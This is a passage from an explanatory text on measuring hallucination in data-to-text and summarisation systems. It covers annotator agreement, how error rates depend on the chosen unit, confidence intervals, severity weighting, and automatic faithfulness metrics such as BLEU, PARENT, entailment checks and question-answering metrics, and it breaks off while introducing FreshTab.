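Suppose two people check a hotel highlight about a large pool near the beach. One marks "large" because the description lists a small pool. The other misses this error but marks "near the beach" because the description doesn't mention a beach. Both would say the highlight contains an error, so their yes-or-no labels agree, but their span F1 is zero.

*HotelCheckSpan* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2026) examines a dataset of hotel summaries with spans marked as incorrect, misleading or not checkable. Agreement varied substantially with the level of measurement, and agreement on whole examples could hide disagreement about spans. Comparing soft and hard F1 showed that annotators disagreed about both where errors were and what kind they were.

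In the three researchers' 2025 hotel study, 124 crowd workers marked spans in 496 highlights, with two people per highlight. Soft F1 between the two sets of annotators was 0.34 for longer hotel descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones. Hard F1 was 0.20 and 0.11, respectively.

Much of this work was probably poor. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, which included a highlight that described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Experts from the hotel company examined 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked facts as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. The annotation cost almost £800. The researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements.

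Choosing annotators carefully may not solve the problem entirely. Dušek describes a later comparison that used experts and carefully chosen crowd workers, in which only about half of the human-marked spans were correct. The basketball annotators' kappa of 0.79 is much higher than any of the hotel scores, but it is a different measure, and the researchers calculated it after cleaning up the annotations. The basketball annotators also knew the sport and were mostly checking numbers and names, while hotel highlights are advertising, full of phrases like "a local gem".

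### Averaging bias

Whole-text labels may also be too lenient. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators accept a summary when most of it is right, because checking every sentence of a long text is hard.

They tested this on four text summarisation benchmarks, which give each summary one label. Since they had no human labels for individual sentences, they had five LLM judges mark every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They combined these marks by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule because a single 0 makes the whole summary 0, or the mean, which gives partial credit. For a summary of three sentences with one error, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

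In most comparisons, the whole-text labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum, although they should correlate better with the minimum if annotators apply the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough. The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the largest and most accurate judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better |
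|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Some of the gaps are tiny, but Zhang and colleagues found in a simulation that a large bias can produce a small gap. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean would lead by only 0.03 even if 60% of the labels came from averaging.

They also checked by hand some of the summaries that were labeled "faithful" but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. Such summaries made up 2% of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them per benchmark, looking at the sentences that all five judges had flagged, and confirmed 61 of 78 as unfaithful. The annotator couldn't see the judges' verdicts but labeled only flagged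 sentences, so the check was not completely blind.

The correlations depend heavily on the judges. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence, the minimum drops to 0 while the mean barely moves, so inaccurate judges could make the mean look better even if the annotators were strict. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before the test stopped working, and compared the judges with human labels for the sentences of 100 summaries. All five judges were accurate enough, but on AggreFact-Other the annotator found more than half of the sentences unclear or fragmentary, which left only 28 for this check. For two of the judges, the labels on that benchmark correlated even better with the maximum, which would mean that annotators accepted a summary if any one sentence was right. Annotators are very unlikely to have done this, so the result for AggreFact-Other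 deserves little weight.

The benchmark labels also come from different annotation methods. According to *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024), one of the datasets in AggreFact used ratings from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as faithful. In another, annotators marked errors sentence by sentence, and a summary counted as faithful if no sentence had any. Those annotators never judged the whole summary, so they could not average across its sentences.

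The manual check is therefore better evidence than the correlations. It shows that summaries labeled "faithful" can contain errors, but not why annotators gave them that label, because an annotator who overlooks a wrong sentence gives the same label as one who notices and forgives it. Both are more likely when the rest of the summary is good. Either way, whole-text labels will make models look more faithful than they are.

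Having annotators label each sentence and letting a program apply the strict rule should help, but the same problem may occur within sentences. Zhang and colleagues split about 10,000 human-labelled sentences into smaller claims, roughly five per sentence, and had the judges check each claim. The sentence labels again correlated better with the mean of the claim scores than with the minimum, for every judge on both datasets. With Qwen3-32B on the TofuEval dataset, the correlation was 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum.

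The evidence for this second result is weaker. A judge that is right about 90% of claims would pass all five claims in a faithful sentence only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which puts the minimum at a disadvantage. When the researchers reviewed 20 "faithful" sentences in which all the judges had flagged a claim, they confirmed nine errors. Several involved numbers. In one sentence, sales-tax collection had risen by 40%, but in the source it stood at 40%, compared with 32% a year earlier.

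The study covered only summaries of text, but this kind of mistake also matters for data-to-text generation because sentences about tables and charts often contain several numbers. Annotators who have to check each number separately, or mark which words are wrong, are less likely to miss one wrong number in an otherwise correct sentence.

### What papers leave out

To judge whether an error count is reliable, a reader has to know who the annotators were, what instructions they had and how well they agreed. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in papers from major language-technology conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024. They searched 12,418 papers with a program, read the 150 most relevant and identified 64 human evaluations of hallucination, nine of them about data-to-text generation. Labels were the most common method,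 used in 28 evaluations, while 14 used rating scales and 12 used spans.

| Missing information | Evaluations, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Quality checks on the annotation | 41 |
| Annotators' pay | 37 |
| What the annotation screen looked like | 34 |
| Any agreement score | 27 |
| Annotation guidelines | 18 |
| Number of annotators | 11 |
| A definition of hallucination | 5 |

Only eight evaluations reported all ten details that the survey looked for. Papers that described their guidelines rarely included examples, which appeared in just six cases. Some definitions were too vague to apply consistently, such as a score of 0 for "no stuff that is not factual".

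Papers at ACL and EMNLP, the two most prestigious conferences in the survey, left out key details more often than papers at the smaller INLG. This surprised the researchers because ACL and EMNLP, unlike INLG, use a checklist to ask authors for several of these details.

A single researcher read each paper in the survey, and the team did not measure how well its members agreed, although two of them later rechecked all the entries.

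Of the 37 evaluations that reported agreement, 20 had high scores, 15 had medium scores and two had low scores. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers left out low scores for fear that reviewers would reject their papers. They ask reviewers not to reject a paper for low agreement if the annotators were properly trained and tested, since a low score may mean that the texts were hard to judge.

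## How marked errors become a hallucination rate

Once annotators have marked the errors in a set of outputs, researchers calculate a rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of outputs, sentences or words. The choice of denominator can decide which of two models looks more faithful.

### Four units

Four rates are in common use:

- **Share of outputs with an error:** outputs with at least one error, divided by all outputs.
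- **Share of sentences with an error:** sentences with at least one error, divided by all sentences.
- **Errors per output:** all errors, divided by the number of outputs.
- **Errors per 100 words or tokens:** all errors, divided by the total length and multiplied by 100. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

The road-rage output has three errors in three sentences and 48 words. Ul Islam and colleagues also print texts that two of their own models, called Model A and Model B here, wrote about the same chart in 2023. Model A's text gives the correct 53% for receiving a rude gesture but repeats the claim about driving licences. Model B's text includes the 53% and the 26% who had shouted or sworn, and adds nothing from outside the chart.

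| Text | Errors | Sentences with an error | Words | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 system | 3 | 2 of 3 | 48 | 6.3 |
| Model A | 1 | 1 of 3 | 43 | 2.3 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 of 2 | 45 | 0 |
| All three | 4 | 3 of 8 | 136 | 2.9 |

If one system had written all three texts, its hallucination rate could be reported as 67% of outputs, 38% of sentences, 1.3 errors per output or 2.9 errors per 100 words. The sentence rate also depends on how the texts are combined. Pooling all eight sentences gives 38%, with longer texts having more influence, while averaging the shares for each text (67%, 33% and 0%) gives 33%.

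A rate per 100 words can also count either the errors or the words inside them. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* counts each marked stretch of text as one error, whatever its length. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) instead counts the tokens inside the errors, so longer errors weigh more. The two rates differed widely in the outputs that Kasner and Dušek collected from four models. Annotators marked about three errors per 100 tokens, but about a fifth of all words were inside a marked error.

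### From sentences to whole captions

Huang and colleagues had annotators check 1,187 chart captions written by six systems from 2023, a collection they call CHOCOLATE. The annotators found a factual error in 2,762 of the 5,323 sentences (52%), and 974 of the captions (82%) contained at least one such sentence. Both rates come from the same annotations, but the caption rate is higher because a caption counts as erroneous if even one of its sentences has an error.

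The average caption had about 4.5 sentences. If every caption had that length and errors fell on sentences independently, like coin tosses, the share of captions with an error would be

1 − (1 − 0.52)^4.5 ≈ 0.96

The real figure is 14 percentage points lower, for two reasons. The first is that captions vary in length. Suppose half had one sentence and half had eight, which also averages 4.5. About 52% of the short captions and nearly all of the long ones would contain an error, or 76% overall. Short captions have a good chance of containing no errors, and the long ones can't offset this because each caption counts only once, however many errors it contains.

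The second reason is that errors cluster. A model that misreads an axis or confuses two lines is likely to get several sentences wrong in the same caption and none in the next. GPT-4V wrote 100 captions for charts from the Pew Research Center and got 143 of their 775 sentences wrong. Those 143 sentences were all in 50 of the captions, an average of nearly three each. If the errors had been independent, about 79 captions would have contained at least one, assuming the same average length.

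Some of the clustering in the totals comes from mixing good and bad models. Repeating the calculation for each model on each of the two sets of charts, using each group's error rate and average length, lowers the prediction from 96% to about 91%. The remaining nine points come from clustering and uneven lengths within these groups.

Converting a sentence rate into a caption rate requires the individual annotations. If one paper reports errors in 52% of sentences and another reports errors in 82% of captions, their models might be equally faithful.

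### Rankings that reverse

Huang and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit because models write captions of different lengths. On charts from VisText, GPT-4V got 37% of its sentences wrong and UniChart, a smaller model trained on charts, got 43% wrong. But 83% of GPT-4V's captions contained an error, compared with 48% of UniChart's. GPT-4V wrote 5.7 sentences per caption and UniChart wrote 1.6, so GPT-4V had more than three times as many chances to make a mistake in each caption.

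The same thing happens with text about tables and records. In a 2024 study by Kasner and Dušek, annotators checked 500 outputs from each of several models, including the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

| | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 83.8 | 114.9 |
| Errors per output | 3.18 | 3.85 |
| Errors per 100 tokens | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Outputs with an error | 85.6% | 81.2% |

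Llama 2 made fewer errors per output than Mistral, but its texts were shorter. Mistral had the lower error rate after dividing by length (3.85 / 114.9, compared with 3.18 / 83.8 for Llama 2).

Mistral made more errors in total than Llama 2, but it also had more outputs without any error. More than half of Mistral's errors were in weather forecasts, which made up a fifth of the test and had ten errors each on average. A forecast with ten errors counts as only one faulty output. On short descriptions of people, companies and other entities, 33% of Mistral's texts were free of errors, compared with 13% of Llama 2's.

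The choice of unit mattered here because the two models were close. The researchers also tested Zephyr and GPT-3.5, which did better than the first two on all three rates, with GPT-3.5 in first place.

Averaging over different kinds of data can reverse a ranking too. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) trained small models on texts written by a larger one, tested them on Kasner and Dušek's five kinds of data, and used GPT-5.1 to count the errors. One small model made fewer errors per output than another on four of the five kinds, but more on weather forecasts (4.47 against 2.01). Its plain average across the five was therefore worse, at 1.17 against 0.98.

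To keep weather from dominating the average, Song and colleagues first rescaled the errors for each kind of data to run from 0 for the best system to 1 for the worst. On this scale, the first model wins by 0.10 to 0.20. But the result depends on which other systems took part, so rescaled averages can't be compared between papers. One poor system made 16.66 errors per forecast, which stretched the weather scale so far that the difference between 4.47 and 2.01 almost disappeared.

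The best unit depends on what the rate is for. An editor who publishes captions without checking them needs to know how many contain an error. If someone will correct each text by hand, errors per output is a better measure of how much work that will take. Errors per 100 words is the fairest of the four for comparing models that write at different lengths, although it still treats introductory words and words that report data as equally likely to be wrong.

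### Saying less

Huang and colleagues point out that deleting every word of a caption would bring its error rate to zero. A model can also lower its errors per output by writing one safe sentence where another model writes five.

Dividing the number of errors by the number of sentences or words removes the direct reward for brevity but rewards padding. If the 2022 system had added three correct sentences of introduction, its share of sentences with an error would have fallen from 67% to 33% without any error being corrected. A model can also lower its rate at its usual length by avoiding risky content, for example by repeating the title and axis labels and leaving out comparisons and trends.

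A coverage score guards against both tricks because neither omission nor padding can raise it. For the road-rage chart, a simple version is the share of the five bars that a text reports correctly. The 2022 system reported none correctly, Model A one and Model B two, so their coverage is 0%, 20% and 40%. Model B avoided errors and also had the highest coverage.

Scoring how well a text covers a large source requires judging which content matters. Song and colleagues asked two language models to score coverage from 1 to 5, where 5 means the text covers about 90% or more of the important content and 1 means it covers less than 10%. They told the models to ignore writing style, not to reward length, and to count a repeated fact only once. For descriptions of entities, every fact in the source counted as important. For weather, sport, phones and charts, the models had to pick out the main points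 themselves.

These scores showed that a model's error count was improving partly because its output left things out. Song and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on either WebNLG or the restaurant descriptions in E2E, then tested it on the other kinds of data.

| Data | Training set | Errors per output | Coverage (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | WebNLG | 0.65 | 3.23 |
| Phones | E2E | 0.39 | 2.43 |
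| Ice hockey | WebNLG | 0.02 | 3.99 |
| Ice hockey | E2E | 0.00 | 2.56 |

Training on E2E led to fewer errors for both, but the model trained on it left out much more. Song and colleagues suspect that E2E's short records and texts taught it to write cautiously.

Coverage scores are less certain than they look in this table. The two judges agreed fairly well on individual texts describing entities, where Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) was 0.74. For ice hockey, alpha was only 0.28, presumably because the judges had different ideas about what a match report should include. A gap as wide as 3.99 to 2.56 is still informative, but a difference of 0.1 probably isn't.

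### Sampling error

A rate measured on 50 outputs is only an estimate of the rate over all the outputs a model could write. In ul Islam and colleagues' study, 18 of 50 outputs from Model A (36%) contained unsupported statements, compared with 4 of 50 (8%) from Model B, which they had trained on cleaned reference texts. A different set of 50 charts would have produced slightly different rates.

The standard error gives the typical size of this variation. For a share p measured on n outputs, it is

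standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Model A, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 50) = 0.068, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the measured rate, and intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simple formula works badly when errors are rare, so statisticians often use a corrected version, the Wilson interval, which gives 24% to 50% for Model A and 3% to 19% for Model B.

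These intervals are wide, but they don't overlap. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 0.078. The difference of 28 points therefore has an interval of about 13 to 43 points. Model B is very likely better, but the improvement could be modest or huge. If Model B had made errors in 12 outputs instead of 4, the interval would have run from −6 to 30 points, and the experiment would have been inconclusive.

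A model may make errors even if a sample of its outputs contains none. The researchers found no contradictions in Model A's 50 outputs, but the Wilson interval for 0 of 50 extends to 7%. A model that contradicts one chart in 20 would produce 50 outputs with no contradictions about 8% of the time.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but sentences from the same caption are not. Treating CHOCOLATE's 5,323 sentences as independent would make its intervals too narrow, because three related errors in one caption are closer to one independent observation than to three. Clustered standard errors correct for this. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, they can be more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones when a test samples the same item repeatedly. Another remedy is to resample the data many times and measure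 how much the rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Captions could likewise be resampled together with all their sentences.

Confidence intervals don't account for annotators' mistakes. If annotators overlook a tenth of the errors, checking more outputs will narrow the interval, but the estimated rate will still be too low.

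### Comparing systems on the same sources

Some sources are much harder to describe than others. Kasner and Dušek's annotators found fewer errors per output in GPT-3.5's text than in Llama 2's whenever both models described the same kind of data. But they found 2.57 errors per output in GPT-3.5's weather forecasts and 1.89 in Llama 2's descriptions of entities, so comparing only those two figures would make Llama 2 look more faithful.

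Giving every system the same sources removes this problem and makes the comparison more precise. If a crowded chart is hard for both models, it raises both error rates but has little effect on the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating the difference on each item and reporting the standard error of these differences.

ul Islam and colleagues used the same 50 charts for both models, so a paired analysis is possible. It uses only the charts on which one model made an error and the other didn't. The published totals don't give this number, but they set limits on it:

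- If Model B failed only on charts where Model A also failed, 14 charts separate them, all in Model B's favour. The interval for the difference is then about 16 to 40 points.
- If they never failed on the same chart, 22 charts separate them, 18 in Model B's favour and 4 in Model A's. The interval is then about 11 to 45 points.

Model B does better in both cases. The first case is more precise than the unpaired interval of 13 to 43 points and the second is less precise, so pairing helps only if the models tend to make errors on the same charts, which they usually do. If researchers published the result for each chart, readers could do the calculation exactly.

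Huang and colleagues say they drew 100 charts at random for each model and dataset, which suggests that their six systems did not all describe the same charts. A small difference in hallucination rate between two systems could simply mean that one had easier charts.

### Severity weights

All these rates count a wrong headline figure and a harmless extra detail as one error each. Translation researchers often ask annotators to rate each error's severity, then add up points weighted by severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) counts a minor error as 1 point and tests weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. The weight can change which of two captions scores better. A caption with one major error beats a caption with four minor errors if a major error counts as 3 points, but loses to it if a major error counts as 5.

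The most severe category has the greatest effect. A critical error counts as 10 in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) and as 25 in *LQM* (2026), which also divides by the number of words:

score = 100 × (1 − total weight / words), with a minimum of 0

If an annotator marks the two true but unsupported claims in the road-rage output as minor errors and the wrong percentage as a major one (5 points), the total weight is 7 and the score is 100 × (1 − 7/48) = 85. If the annotator marks the wrong percentage as critical instead, the total weight rises to 27 and the same text scores 44.

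*Error Span Annotation* (2024) offers some evidence for how heavily to weight major errors. Annotators marked errors in translations as minor or major and also gave each passage an overall score. Counting a major error as 4.8 minor ones, close to the usual 5, matched the overall scores best. The raw number of errors also matched these scores better than the number divided by length, which suggests that readers react to the number of mistakes rather than their density. The same weight may not suit charts, where one wrong number may be the only thing a reader remembers. Publishing the unweighted counts alongside the weighted score lets readers apply their own weights.

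Limiting how many errors annotators can mark has a similar effect. The annotators in *Experts, Errors, and Context* marked at most five errors per passage, choosing the most severe. Under that rule, a weather forecast with ten errors would have the same number of marked errors as one with five.

### What a rate has to state

Readers can compare two rates only if each comes with its unit, the rule for what counts as an error, any weights or limits, and who or what marked the errors. They also need the model version and date, the number and kind of sources, and whether every system had the same sources. Each rate should also come with the average output length, a confidence interval and a coverage score.

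For GPT-4V's captions of VisText charts, most of this fits into a few lines:

GPT-4V (gpt-4-vision-preview, 2023) made at least one factual error in 83 of 100 captions (95% interval 74% to 89%) and in 213 of the 574 sentences in those captions (37%). Trained crowd workers marked the errors. Unsupported statements counted as errors, but omissions and bad grammar did not.

Huang and colleagues did not score coverage, so we can't tell whether UniChart's much lower hallucination rate (48% of captions) comes from reading the charts better or just from producing captions that contain very little information.

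## Automatic metrics for text about tables

Thomson and Reiter's protocol cost about $30 per basketball report. A developer who changes a model every day can't pay that for thousands of outputs, so researchers also use automatic metrics, programs that score an output without a human reader. They test a metric by running it on texts that people have already judged and measuring how well its scores correlate with the human ones, which is called meta-evaluation.

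How well a metric performs depends on whether it is tested on single texts or on averages for whole systems. Averaging over hundreds of texts cancels out many wrong verdicts, so a metric can rank systems correctly and still do little better than chance on any one text.

### Word overlap

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in a reference text. Suppose the reference text for the road-rage chart contains the first sentence below, and a model writes the second:

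> More drivers had shouted or sworn than had made a rude gesture.
>
> More drivers had made a rude gesture than had shouted or sworn.

The chart gives 26% for shouting or swearing and 17% for making a rude gesture, so the model has the comparison backwards. But all 12 of its words are in the reference text, along with 10 of its 11 two-word phrases, 6 of its 10 three-word phrases and 3 of its 9 four-word phrases. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, with a penalty for short outputs that doesn't apply here:

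BLEU = (12/12 × 10/11 × 6/10 × 3/9)^(1/4) = 0.65

The sentence "Shouting or swearing was more common than making rude gestures" is correct, but it shares no two-word phrase with the reference text and scores 0.

BLEU also rewards errors that the output shares with the reference text. If the reference text mentioned driving licences, a model would gain points for mentioning them too. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui et al., 2019) shows a related problem in WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies and their fact boxes. One reference text says that Michael Dahlquist drummed in the Seattle band Silkworm, a detail missing from his fact box. An output that put him in the Grateful Dead scored 0.79 because it kept the wording about a band, while an output that replaced this with his correct birthplace scored 0.73. Crowd workers found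 that 62% of WikiBio's reference texts contained something the table didn't support.

On RotoWire, the less accurate of two systems got the higher BLEU score. Wiseman and colleagues' best neural network scored 14.5 out of 100, and a template system scored 6.8. By their own fact-checking metric, 72% of the network's facts were correct, compared with 99% of the template system's.

BERTScore compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, so it can recognise synonyms. But it can also give a high score to a text that contradicts the reference. In an example from Dušek, the forecast "Skies will be mostly clear" scores 0.916 out of 1 against a reference forecast of mostly cloudy skies with showers.

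### Extracting facts and looking them up

Wiseman and colleagues built their fact-checking metric for RotoWire in 2017. Its inputs are a report and the game's records, and it works in three steps:

1. A program finds every pair of a name and a value in the same sentence, such as "Russell Westbrook" and "50".
2. A classifier predicts how they are related, for example that 50 is the player's points, or that they are unrelated.
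3. The program looks up the resulting fact in the records.

The main score is a precision:

precision = extracted facts that are in the records / all extracted facts

Two companion scores compare the extracted facts with those in the reference text. One measures how closely the facts included in the report match those in the reference, and the other measures how closely their order matches.

The researchers labeled the classifier's training data automatically. If a name and value from a human-written report also appeared together in the records, they used the record's type as the label. Some pairs fit several types, since a player can have five rebounds and five assists, and in training any matching type counted as correct. The classifier was over 90% accurate on new examples, but the extractor found only about 60% of the facts it should have.

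To check the extractor, the researchers compared its results with counts by crowd workers of the facts in sentences from 20 games. The share of facts counted as supported can be compared with the extractor's precision.

| Text | Extractor's precision | Share of facts that raters found supported |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Copy | 48% | 42% |
| Joint Copy + Rec | 58% | 56% |
| Joint Copy + Rec + TVD | 61% | 68% |
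| Conditional Copy | 69% | 67% |
| Human-written reports | 92% | 74% |

The same systems score poorly in both columns, and nearly the same systems score well. Neither column measures the error rate exactly. The extractor rejected 8% of the facts in professional reports, and the raters rejected 26%, which suggests that both made mistakes.

The extractor can check only what fits its list of record types. One network wrote that the Houston Rockets had won "in front of their home crowd" when they were playing in Utah, but this phrase contains no value to look up. The misleading sentence about Isaiah Thomas would also pass, because its number is correct. Facts spread over several sentences are also hard to extract. *Text-to-Table* (2021) reports that some information in RotoWire can be extracted only with context from other sentences.

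The method also needs a new extractor for every kind of data. Dhingra and colleagues trained one for WikiBio, where the facts are much more varied, and it reached an F1 of only 35%.

### PARENT

Dhingra and colleagues' metric, PARENT, compares the output with both the table and a reference text, without using an extractor. It first gives each phrase a weight w, which estimates how well the table supports the phrase. In the simplest version, w is the share of the phrase's words that occur anywhere in the table, including the attribute names.

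For precision, a phrase in the output earns full credit if it is in the reference text, and otherwise earns w:

precision = total credit / number of phrases in the output

Recall has two parts. The first covers the reference text, where the weights make unsupported phrases count for less:

R_ref = total w of the reference phrases that the output repeats / total w of all reference phrases

The second, R_table, takes each value in the table, finds the share of its words that the output contains in the right order, and averages these shares. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

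recall = R_ref^(1 − λ) × R_table^λ

By default, 1 − λ is the reference text's R_table, so a reference that covers the table poorly has less influence. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

The E2E record for Cotto has three values: name Cotto, type coffee shop, and near The Bakers. Suppose the reference text is "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop", which adds a price that isn't in the record and omits the location. The reference covers two of the three values, so λ is 1/3. PARENT normally uses phrases of one to four words, but this example uses single words for simplicity.

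| Output | Precision | R_ref | R_table | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cotto is a cheap coffee shop | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Cotto is a pub near The Bakers | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| The Bakers is a coffee shop near Cotto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third output, "pub" is the only one of seven words that appears in neither the table nor the reference text, so precision is 6/7. The output repeats one of the three supported words in the reference text (Cotto, coffee, shop) and two of the three table values, so recall is 0.33^(2/3) × 0.67^(1/3) = 0.42. F1 is 0.56.

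The first output gets full marks although it differs from the reference text, as PARENT was designed to allow. But the unsupported word "cheap" doesn't lower the second output's precision, because the reference text also contains it. Dhingra and colleagues considered it unlikely that a system would produce the same unsupported phrase as the reference text. A model trained on such texts may do so, as ul Islam and colleagues later found with charts. The fourth output confuses the café with its neighbour and still scores 1. Using longer phrases would lower its score because they wouldn't all match the reference text, but comparing them with the table still wouldn't reveal the error, because w ignores word order.

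To test PARENT, the researchers collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of texts for 1,100 WikiBio tables. Across four very different systems, PARENT's scores correlated at 0.91 with human preferences, compared with 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 versions of one neural network, the figures were 0.76 and 0.41. ROUGE, another overlap metric, had a correlation of −0.59 across those versions, so a developer who relied on it would tend to pick the worse ones. On single pairs of texts, however, PARENT agreed with the human choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The workers chose the better text overall, taking into account how natural and informative it was, so these figures don't measure faithfulness alone.

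*Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces PARENT-T, a later variant of PARENT that ignores the reference text and gives credit only for words in the table. PARENT-T therefore doesn't reward a word like "cheap" that appears in the reference but not in the table, but it also penalises ordinary words such as "is" and "a". The paper's best model had a PARENT-T precision of 44%, while human raters put its precision at 80%.

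### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used an existing entailment model without further training. The model accepts only text, so they first used templates to turn each fact in the record into a sentence. When they had no better template, they used "The [attribute] of [subject] is [value]".

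They then ran the model in both directions. To find omissions, they used the output as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. To find additions, they used all the facts together as the premise and the whole output as the hypothesis. A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three results.

In their example, the record lists Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

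| Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | Omission |
| Output | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.97 | Passed |
| Both facts | Output | 0.11 | Addition |

The confidence score for the output is the lowest of the three probabilities, 0.04.

The method doesn't reliably separate contradictions from unsupported statements. Nothing in the record conflicts with bringing children, but the model gave contradiction a probability of 0.72. The method also can't locate the wrong words, because it checks the whole output for additions at once.

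On E2E, the entailment method's verdicts matched those of a script written for the dataset in 93% of cases. On WebNLG, they matched crowd workers' ratings in just over 75%. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged the method right in 45 of those from E2E and 42 of those from WebNLG, so its accuracy was probably higher than these agreement rates.

Its confidence scores correlated with the WebNLG ratings at about 0.63. Earlier work found correlations of 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, another overlap metric, but both need reference texts.

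The method was less accurate on text with more varied wording. Compared with expert labels, it was 98% accurate on outputs from the neural system TGen but only 70% on human-written descriptions. For example, it rejected "cheap" for a price below £20. Both datasets also have short records that the text should cover completely. A summary of a basketball game isn't expected to cover the whole record, so only the check for additions would make sense there.

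### Questions and answers

Another approach is to ask the same question of the data and the text. Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *Data-QuestEval*, use one model to write questions and another to answer them. Questions based on the output, answered from the data, reveal additions. Questions based on the data, answered from the output, reveal omissions. In simplified form, the score is the average similarity between the expected and actual answers:

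score = (1 / number of questions) × Σ similarity(expected answer, actual answer)

The metric uses BERTScore for the similarity, so that "French" can match "France".

In one record, James Craig Watson discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. For a correct output, the question "Who discovered 101 Helena?" gets the right answer and scores 1. A garbled output includes a "James Patson" who died in California. The question of where he died scores 0 because the data doesn't contain an answer. A developer can read the questions to see why a text scored badly.

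Rebuffel and colleagues had no ready-made set of questions about structured data, so they generated questions from the reference texts and paired them with the matching records to train Data-QuestEval's models. On WebNLG, the metric's correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio, which has larger tables and unreliable reference texts, its correlation was only 0.18, still the best result, ahead of PARENT at 0.10.

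PARENT's correlation of 0.10 is far below the 0.91 that Dhingra and colleagues found on the same dataset, probably because Rebuffel and colleagues compared scores for individual texts, whereas Dhingra and colleagues compared averages for whole systems. The systems and raters were also different.

Any error that no question covers goes unnoticed, and a wrong answer from the question-answering model lowers the score of a correct text.

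### Checkers trained on tables

Unlike the entailment model in Dušek and Kasner's method, the language models TAPAS and TAPEX take tables as input. According to *TabVer* (2024), TAPAS has extra inputs that encode a word's position in the table. TAPEX was trained to imitate a program that runs database queries, so its training includes operations such as counting and comparing.

To turn them into checkers, researchers train both on *TabFact* (2019), a collection of true and false statements about tables. People made the false statements by rewriting true ones. A classifier that saw only the statements did no better than guessing, which suggests that their wording doesn't give the answer away. A trained checker takes a table and a sentence and returns "entailed" or "refuted", and the metric is the share of sentences it accepts:

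score = sentences labelled "entailed" / all sentences

*PLOG* (2022) introduced these scores because an older checker was only 65% accurate on TabFact and accepted too many false statements. TAPAS reaches 81% and TAPEX 84%, according to *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

Zhao and colleagues also compared each system's average score with human judgments on LogicNLG, a dataset of Wikipedia tables. The correlation was 0.71 for TAPAS and 0.80 for TAPEX. A prompted GPT-4 was slightly less accurate than either on TabFact, but its correlation on LogicNLG was 0.82. The researchers suspect that the trained checkers had adapted too closely to TabFact's rewritten statements, whose errors differ from those that models make.

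### FreshTab

LogicNLG is also old enough for current models to have seen its tables in training. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) study how models and metrics cope with new tables. Their program searches for Wikipedia pages that are new or describe recent events, takes one table from each and labels its topic as sport, politics, culture or other. It can produce a new dataset every month.

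They compared three sets of English tables:

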